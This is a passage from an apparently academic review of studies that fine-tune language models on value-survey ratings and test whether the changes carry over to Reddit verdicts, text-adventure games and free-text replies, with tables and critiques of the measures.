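Demographic descriptions leave out most of what makes people differ. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) instead described each person by their own survey answers in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They turned 253 World Values Survey questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". The model read up to 200 statements from one person and predicted which of several new statements that person would make.

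The test covered 800 people who were not in the training data and used three different sets of 39 questions. The model predicts which side a person is on in the coarse version of the task, and also how strongly they feel in the fine version.

| Predictor | Coarse | Fine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 54.3% | 38.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% | 49.5% |
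| Most common answer | 65.0% | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| Most similar respondents, from 1,600 people | 70.4% | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Most similar respondents, from everyone in the training data | 73.7% | 59.5% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 74.7% | 60.6% | 67.7% |

Neither GPT-4o nor the original Llama did better than always guessing the most common answer. The fine-tuned model beat that baseline by almost 11 points, so it used what it read about each person. It was also compared with a simple method that finds similar respondents and copies their majority answer. The model, which was trained on 1,600 examples per question, beat this method by only 1.1 points when the method could search about 92,000 people, and by 5.3 points when it could search 1,600.

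These results don't show how the model would handle new questions, because all 253 questions appear in the training data. The model could learn directly that people who often attend religious services tend to believe in life after death. To test whether it can work out such links for an unfamiliar question, researchers would have to leave some questions out of training. Huang and colleagues' test of complete questionnaires, described in the section on measuring consistency, left items out of training, but at test time the models worked from their own earlier answers instead of a real person's.

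Richer descriptions of people may help more than their survey answers do. Ziaei cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that used two-hour interviews to simulate the participants. The simulations reproduced participants' General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

### Do the findings conflict?

The table compares the studies that held out questions.

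| Study | Training material | Training target | Gain on new questions | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 3,229 questions | Distribution in each group | Distance down 32% to 40% on OpinionQA | At least three times the distance between human samples |
| Cao and colleagues | 150 questions | Distribution in each country | 1 − JSD up by .192 or .021, depending on the Llama3 version | Too little variation between countries |
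| Kolluri and colleagues | Experiments from a set of 210 | Individual answers | Distance down 26% to 30% on new experiments | The best method for distributions isn't the best for individuals |
| Ziaei | 15 questions | Individual answers | Distance down 12% to 28%, accuracy up 8 to 15 points | Spread retention down by 0.05 to 0.14 |

Much of the apparent conflict between the negative study and the positive ones comes from reporting different measures. On Wasserstein distance, their results are much alike. Ziaei's supervised and DPO models all moved closer to human answers on new questions, while the spread of their answers fell. Both can happen because the distance depends on where the answers lie as well as how spread out they are. Suppose half of a population answers 1 and half answers 3. A model that answers 7 and 9 equally often has the right spread but is 6 points away. If training makes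 it always answer 2, it is only 1 point away but has no spread.

The training target also matters. Suh and colleagues changed only the target for Llama-2-7B. Training on each group's most common answer reduced the distance on OpinionQA from 0.173 to 0.163, while training on the full distribution of answers reduced it to 0.106. Training on single answers, repeated in proportion to their frequency, reduced it to 0.107. A model can therefore learn about disagreement from individual answers, provided that training preserves their frequencies and testers read the model's probabilities.

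The effect of the number of questions is less clear. Training on 3,229 questions probably helps more than training on 15, and Suh and colleagues found that a quarter of their data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from using all of it. But their data has a separate row for each question and each of 22 groups. If they sampled rows at random, nearly every question would still be in the smaller set, and the result would mainly show that the model needs fewer groups per question.

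A direct test could train the same model on 15, 150 and 1,500 questions with the same total number of rows, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. Testers would then score each version's most likely answers and full probabilities on the same new questions. They would compare the scores with two baselines, one that gives every option equal probability and one that reuses the answers to the most similar training question. If the supervised model's probabilities kept the spread of human answers even with 15 questions, the training method and the choice between scoring top answers and full probabilities would explain more of Ziaei's result than the small number of questions.

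## Testing the trained value outside the survey

If trainers want a model to give Security less weight, its advice and decisions have to change as well as its ratings. A survey can't show whether they have, because a model that has learned only a rule for answering survey items can pass every survey test. That rule doesn't specify a response when there is no rating scale, but a broader disposition to give Security less weight should still affect the output.

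Testers can leave the survey in stages. The table starts with the test that most resembles it.

| Test | Example for lowered Security | Other explanation for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text answer to a survey item | "How do you feel about locking your front door?" | The model writes text to fit the rating it learned |
| Choice between values | Spend a bonus on a burglar alarm or on a trip abroad | The options are easy to sort by value, as survey items are |
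| Judgment of a conflict | The refused loan | The model blames people more in general |
| Decisions over many steps | A game that rewards risky moves | The model plays differently because it plays worse |

Free-text answers and choices are easy to collect because testers can adapt the held-out items. Scorers shouldn't know whether a free-text answer came from the Security model or the baseline-tuned one. The safe option should come first in half of the choices. The Deep Value Benchmark also uses choices, but to test what a model infers about a user. Nie and colleagues used judgments and games instead, and they list open-ended advice as future work.

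### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

The judgments come from 2,902 posts on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model can decide that the writer is to blame or not to blame, or give a neutral verdict. Beforehand, GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most central to the conflict and predicted two verdicts, one from someone who holds that value to a high standard and one from someone who holds it to a low standard. For the refused loan, the value is Security, the high-standard verdict is that the writer is not to blame, and the low-standard verdict is that the writer is to blame.

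Nie and colleagues don't expect lowering one value to reverse a verdict, so they measure how far the probabilities move from those of the baseline-tuned model:

probability gain = change in low-standard verdict − change in high-standard verdict + ½ × change in third verdict

The table gives invented probabilities for the refused loan.

| Verdict | Baseline-tuned model | Security model | Change | Weight |
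|---|---|---|---|---|
| To blame (low standard) | 0.20 | 0.28 | +0.08 | 1 |
| Not to blame (high standard) | 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.12 | −1 |
| Neutral (third verdict) | 0.10 | 0.14 | +0.04 | ½ |

probability gain = 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.22, or 22%

The Security model still puts most of its probability on the refusal being fine. The gain is also easy to misread. Moving all the probability from the high-standard verdict to the low-standard verdict would give a gain of 200%, so a gain of 22% is equivalent to moving 11 percentage points directly from one to the other.

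Two paid annotators checked GPT-4o's labels on 290 posts, about a tenth of those for each value. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 4.10 for the reasonableness of the chosen value and 4.38 for the direction of the verdicts. Their scores were within a point of each other on more than 90% of posts. But they were rating labels that GPT-4o had already proposed, and more than one value can be a reasonable label for the same post. Having people choose the value and verdicts themselves would be a harder test.

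The table shows the gains in percent for the seven values with enough posts.

| Lowered value | Posts | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.51 | 25.62 | 8.72 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.66 | 19.21 | 39.58 |
| Power | 243 | −0.87 | 7.43 | 5.35 |
| Security | 500 | 10.64 | 12.35 | 60.66 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.58 | −2.39 | −3.04 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.48 | 9.04 | 13.98 |
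| Universalism | 500 | 3.62 | 8.17 | 14.55 |
| Weighted average | 2,838 | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |

Five of the seven values had a statistically significant gain in every model. Power had one only in LLaMA3.1, and Conformity had none. These results are much better evidence than any drop in ratings that the training has an effect beyond the survey, because the models never saw a Reddit post or a verdict during value training.

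Qwen3's lead depends on a single adapter, the one for Security, which accounts for 10.7 of the model's 18.5 points. Without the Security posts, Qwen3's average would be 9.5, slightly below LLaMA3.1's 10.2. The significance tests cover variation between posts but not between training runs, so retraining the Security adapter could give a very different figure.

### Could a general shift in verdicts explain the gains?

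A model could earn a positive gain without weighing Security any differently. Suppose the low-standard verdict is blame on 80% of Security posts and not to blame on the other 20%. If training makes the model harsher, so that it moves 10 points of probability towards blame on every post, it gains 20% on most posts and loses 20% on the rest:

0.8 × 20% − 0.2 × 20% = 12%

That is more than the average gain for Falcon3 or LLaMA3.1. Such a shift is plausible, because an adapter that learns to answer 1 where the original model answered 5 might become more negative in general. The comparison with the baseline-tuned model doesn't rule this out, since that model never learned the low ratings.

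Nie and colleagues report each adapter's gain only on posts about the value it was trained to lower. They also don't report how often the low-standard verdict is blame. What is missing is the control described in the section on baselines, a model trained to lower another value. Testers could run every adapter on every post and calculate

specific gain = gain of the Security adapter on Security posts − average gain of the other adapters on the same posts

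If Qwen3's other adapters averaged 45% on Security posts, only about 16 points of its Security adapter's 60.66% would be specific to Security. Adapters trained on values distant from Security, such as Achievement, give the clearest comparison. Running all 30 adapters on the 2,902 posts would take 87,060 short evaluations.

A second control needs no new model output. Testers can calculate the gain separately for posts where the low-standard verdict is "to blame" and posts where it is "not to blame", then average the two gains equally to get a balanced gain. In the example, the model gains 20% on one group and loses 20% on the other, so the balanced gain is zero. A model that really gave Security less weight would have a positive gain in both groups.

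Giving half credit for the third verdict assumes that it lies between the high- and low-standard verdicts. GPT-4o could choose "neutral" as one of those two, which would make the assumption false, so Nie and colleagues repeated the analysis without the half credit. The averages over all ten values barely changed, from 5.02% to 6.13% for Falcon3, from 10.54% to 9.74% for LLaMA3.1 and from 18.33% to 18.93% for Qwen3.

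The averages conceal larger changes for single values. Since the three probability changes must add up to zero, the two versions of the gain together show how far each verdict moved:

change in third verdict = 2 × (gain with half credit − gain without it)

| Adapter | Gain with half credit | Gain without it | Low-standard verdict | High-standard verdict | Third verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
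| Qwen3, Security | 60.66 | 59.67 | +28.8 | −30.8 | +2.0 |
| Falcon3, Universalism | 3.62 | 0.91 | −2.3 | −3.2 | +5.4 |
| Falcon3, Conformity | −3.58 | 1.69 | +6.1 | +4.4 | −10.5 |
| LLaMA3.1, Conformity | −2.39 | −2.70 | −1.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

Qwen3's Security adapter moved nearly 30 points of probability from the high-standard to the low-standard verdict, so the half credit doesn't explain its large gain. Falcon3's success on Universalism looks doubtful, because the low-standard verdict became less likely and the gain came from the third verdict. Without the half credit, the gain is no longer significant. Falcon3's Conformity adapter mostly stopped giving the third verdict and moved towards both of the others.

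The Hedonism results are also hard to explain by a drop in how much the models value hedonism. Falcon3's ratings of held-out Hedonism statements didn't fall at all, yet its gain on Hedonism posts was 8.13%. LLaMA3.1's and Qwen3's ratings fell by only 0.58 and 0.30 points, but their gains were about 17% to 18%. With 20 posts and two held-out statements, this mismatch could be chance, or the survey test could have missed a real change. A general shift in verdicts would also produce this pattern.

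### Raising values instead of lowering them

Nie and colleagues also trained adapters to rate the target value at 6. If an adapter changes verdicts because of the value, raising the value should move the verdicts in the opposite direction, so a negative gain is the intended result for these adapters.

| Average over ten values | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lowered | 5.02 | 10.54 | 18.33 |
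| Value raised | −0.61 | −3.61 | −2.11 |

The effect is in the right direction on average, but it is much weaker. One likely reason is that the original models already rated most values highly, so training towards a 6 changed fewer answers.

For Self-direction and Achievement, the gain changed sign between lowering and raising the value in all three models. Qwen3's gain for Self-direction was 8.72% after lowering and −11.89% after raising. This counts against the idea that any large change to the weights shifts verdicts in the same direction. A general change in tone could still explain the result, because a model trained to give 1s could become harsher and one trained to give 6s more lenient. Lowering Security produced the largest gain in the study, but raising it moved Qwen3 by 2.49% and Falcon3 by 2.06%, both in the wrong direction.

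### Two other methods

Fine-tuning on ratings produced larger average gains than the study's two alternatives, DPO and activation steering. DPO trained the model to prefer a statement opposing the target value over one endorsing it. Steering was applied to the outputs of either the model's attention layers or whole blocks of layers.

| Method | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
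| Fine-tuning on ratings | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |
| DPO | 1.13 | −3.59 | 0.29 |
| Steering, attention | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Steering, block | −0.75 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

Nie and colleagues don't report how far DPO or steering lowered survey ratings, so DPO might have lowered a value without affecting verdicts, or it might not have lowered the value at all. A larger gain also doesn't show that ratings are the better training material until someone has checked that the gain is specific to the target value.

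### Why Conformity did not transfer

Training clearly lowered Conformity in the survey. Ratings of held-out statements fell by 2.32 points in Falcon3, 1.88 in LLaMA3.1 and 3.13 in Qwen3, but no model had a positive gain on Conformity posts. (The drops of 0.00, 0.30 and 0.58 points given earlier for Benevolence, Hedonism and Conformity all belong to Hedonism, in Falcon3, Qwen3 and LLaMA3.1. Ratings of every other value fell by at least 1.5 points in every model.)

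A rule that applied only to the survey would produce this result. A large drop in ratings is also a poor predictor of the gain for other values. The rank correlation between the drop and the gain is 0.43 in Falcon3, 0.50 in LLaMA3.1 and 0.07 in Qwen3, but with only seven values, none of these can be distinguished from zero.

Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the training statements affected transfer. Most Conformity statements are about following rules or holding back, and only 20% contain an action word such as "choose" or "support", compared with about half the statements for values outside the conservation group (Conformity, Tradition and Security). They had GPT-4o rewrite the Conformity statements to describe things a person actively does. For three values that had transferred well, they did the reverse, changing "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel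 in my studies" to "Clear personal goals in education are important for maintaining motivation in my studies". They then trained new adapters and tested them on the same posts.

| Value and rewrite | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, more active | −3.58 → 3.55 | −2.39 → 2.81 | −3.04 → 2.03 |
| Benevolence, less active | 3.48 → −0.57 | 9.04 → 1.32 | 13.98 → 10.36 |
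| Universalism, less active | 3.62 → −0.22 | 8.17 → 2.16 | 14.55 → −11.76 |

Self-direction, the third value with less active statements, also had smaller gains in every model, falling from 8.72% to 0.33% in Qwen3. The effect appeared in both directions, which makes it more convincing than a single successful rewrite. GPT-4o's labels also can't fully explain the Conformity result, because the labels stayed the same while the gains became positive.

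It is less clear why wording matters. Statements about actions may be closer to the posts, which also describe what people did. Or the active statements may no longer be purely about Conformity. Someone who organises a neighbourhood clean-up to respect local norms is also being helpful, so a lower rating could affect Benevolence. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to preserve the value when rewriting the statements, but they don't report having people check the results. They also don't report survey drops for the new adapters, so weaker transfer could mean that the model learned the ratings less well.

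Qwen3's result for Universalism doesn't easily fit any of these explanations. The gain fell to −11.76%, so the model moved firmly towards the high-standard verdict after learning to rate Universalism low. If less active wording had only weakened the training signal, the gain should have shrunk towards zero. The result looks more like an unrelated change in verdicts, and running the new adapter on posts about other values would test this.

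If a model had broadly come to care less about a value, it shouldn't matter much whether its training statements said "I set my own goals" or "my own goals are important to me". The strong effect of wording suggests that survey training teaches something narrower than the value itself, even when it affects verdicts.

### Decisions in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of text adventure games. The model reads each scene, chooses from a numbered list of actions and tries to earn points by completing achievements. The games also count the model's ethical violations and record how much power it gains. Nie and colleagues used the games to test two values. The table shows changes from the baseline-tuned model.

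| Measure | Lowered value | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | Achievement | −9.55 | −3.08 | −7.30 |
| | Power | −5.20 | −2.21 | +6.64 |
| Points | Achievement | −29.13 | −2.07 | −19.50 |
| | Power | −24.47 | −2.73 | +8.23 |
| Violations | Achievement | −1.43 | −0.54 | −4.95 |
| | Power | −3.25 | +3.26 | −2.12 |

Lowering Achievement reduced the score, points and violations in all three models, as expected from a player who cares less about success. Lowering Power had mixed effects. The training statements for Power are mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the games measure power-seeking and the harm it causes, so the training and the test corresponded only loosely.

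The Power adapters also serve as a control for the Achievement adapters. Lowering Power made LLaMA3.1 lose slightly more points than lowering Achievement did, and it made Falcon3 lose nearly as many. Only Qwen3 shows an effect clearly specific to Achievement. Nie and colleagues report no uncertainty for these figures, although the models' choices were partly random.

An adapter might also score lower because it plays badly. The ten adapters for each model lost an average of 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.2 to 2.0 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The adapters therefore lost little ability on average, though an individual adapter could have lost much more.

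The games also share some features with the survey format. The prompt lists "target achievements" and asks for a single integer, and the Achievement adapter had learned to answer statements about achievement with the digit 1. The actions are numbered from 0, so a model that kept answering 1 would repeatedly choose the second action and probably score badly. Shuffling the actions at each step or labelling them with letters would show whether this happened.

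### Survey profiles and ordinary replies

A change in ratings may not carry over to a model's other output because its survey answers predicted that output poorly even before training. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared survey answers with other output in eight open models that had no survey training. They used 104 real questions from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and completed a 21-item PVQ. A reply counted as a Security reply, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with people's Security scores.

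For each model, Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability of every reply, averaged these for each value and ranked the ten values by their averages. They then compared this ranking with the model's answers to the 40-item and 21-item PVQ. The two questionnaires agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the ranking based on replies correlated at only 0.31 with the longer questionnaire and 0.28 with the shorter one.

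These two correlations depend heavily on how the score treats length. The log-probability of a reply is the sum over its tokens, so longer replies score lower. A 100-token reply averaging −1.5 per token scores −150, while a 150-token reply averaging −1.2 scores −180, although its tokens were more likely on average. When Song and colleagues used the average per token, the correlations fell to −0.04 and −0.16. Agreement is low either way, but the change shows that the reply-based measure is unstable, which may account for some of the disagreement.

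Models were also much less consistent in their replies than in the survey. On the 40-item PVQ, the value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, where random grouping would explain 23%. For replies, the value explained about 4%, no more than random grouping. One likely reason is that survey items make their subject obvious. Models identified the value behind PVQ items fairly well, with average F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.72, but scored 0.09 on the replies. When the researchers rewrote the 40 items to make their subject less obvious, the share of variation explained fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.078). Similar rewriting had a clearer effect on a personality questionnaire, reducing the share from 49% to 24%.

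Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning, the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is more relevant to survey training. In four pairs of models, the share of variation explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original items but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten ones. Instruction tuning also changed the replies similarly across the four pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78. Within each pair, however, the values that changed in the replies were unrelated to those that changed in the survey, with a cosine similarity of −0.10. Training can therefore affect both consistently without the survey changes predicting the changes in the replies.

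Song and colleagues also told seven models to act as a particular kind of person, such as a man, a woman, or someone right-wing or left-wing, and compared the resulting shifts with differences between 37,398 respondents in the European Social Survey. Shifts on the 40-item PVQ resembled the human differences (average cosine similarity 0.60), but shifts in the replies did not (−0.03).

They describe the shifts in the replies as incoherent, because these matched the human pattern for women (0.62) and ran against it for men (−0.59). Their figures for individual values suggest a simpler explanation. The shifts for the male and female personas have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, and those for the right-wing and left-wing personas about 0.92. Giving the model any persona seems to have changed its replies in much the same way. Since men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions,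 one shared shift must match one group and run against the other. Comparing the two personas directly, instead of each with a model that had no persona, would remove the shared part. A general shift in verdicts could make the Reddit results misleading in the same way.

### How much agreement to ask for

People's survey answers and behaviour also diverge, so one could object that these tests hold models to a standard that people don't meet. Human data from Song and colleagues partly support this objection. In 24,320 ratings by 559 people, participants identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profile, but the partial correlation was only 0.060, which accounts for less than half a percent of the remaining variation. Participants were only rating text on a screen, and actual behaviour may be even harder to predict. Schwartz's correlation between Security and alcohol use in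 South Africa was just as small.

Single ratings make the link look weaker than it is, because other influences partly cancel out over many cases. If one judgment has a correlation of r with a value, and judgments have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the average of k judgments has a correlation of

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If single judgments correlate with the value at r = 0.10 and with each other at ρ = 0.05, the average of 50 judgments correlates with the value at 0.38. People's average ratings of the replies also showed some of the structure that the models' probabilities lacked. The value of a reply explained 8.4% of the variation in people's ratings, against 2.3% expected by chance. Song and colleagues warn against comparing these effect sizes directly with the models', because people rated replies they were shown, while the models assigned probabilities to them.

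The objection also overlooks a difference in design. Studies of people compare individuals who differ in income, upbringing and much else, which weakens any correlation. A fine-tuning test compares two versions of the same model on the same posts, so even a small effect should be detectable. If gains on single posts have a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 500 posts has a standard error of

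40 / √500 ≈ 1.8 points

A reasonable test therefore requires only a small effect in the right direction. The adapter's gain on posts about its target value should be larger than other adapters' gains on the same posts, and it should be positive whichever verdict the low standard favours. It should also recur with a new training seed. Most verdicts can stay the same, and the gain doesn't need to be proportional to the drop in ratings.

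The number of formats a model should pass depends on its purpose. If a developer wants it to give advice that reflects a profile, free-text advice is the most important test, and a gain on fixed verdicts is only a reason to run that test. Each value also needs to be tested separately, because the same kind of training moved LLaMA3.1's verdicts by 25.62% for Self-direction but in the wrong direction for Conformity.
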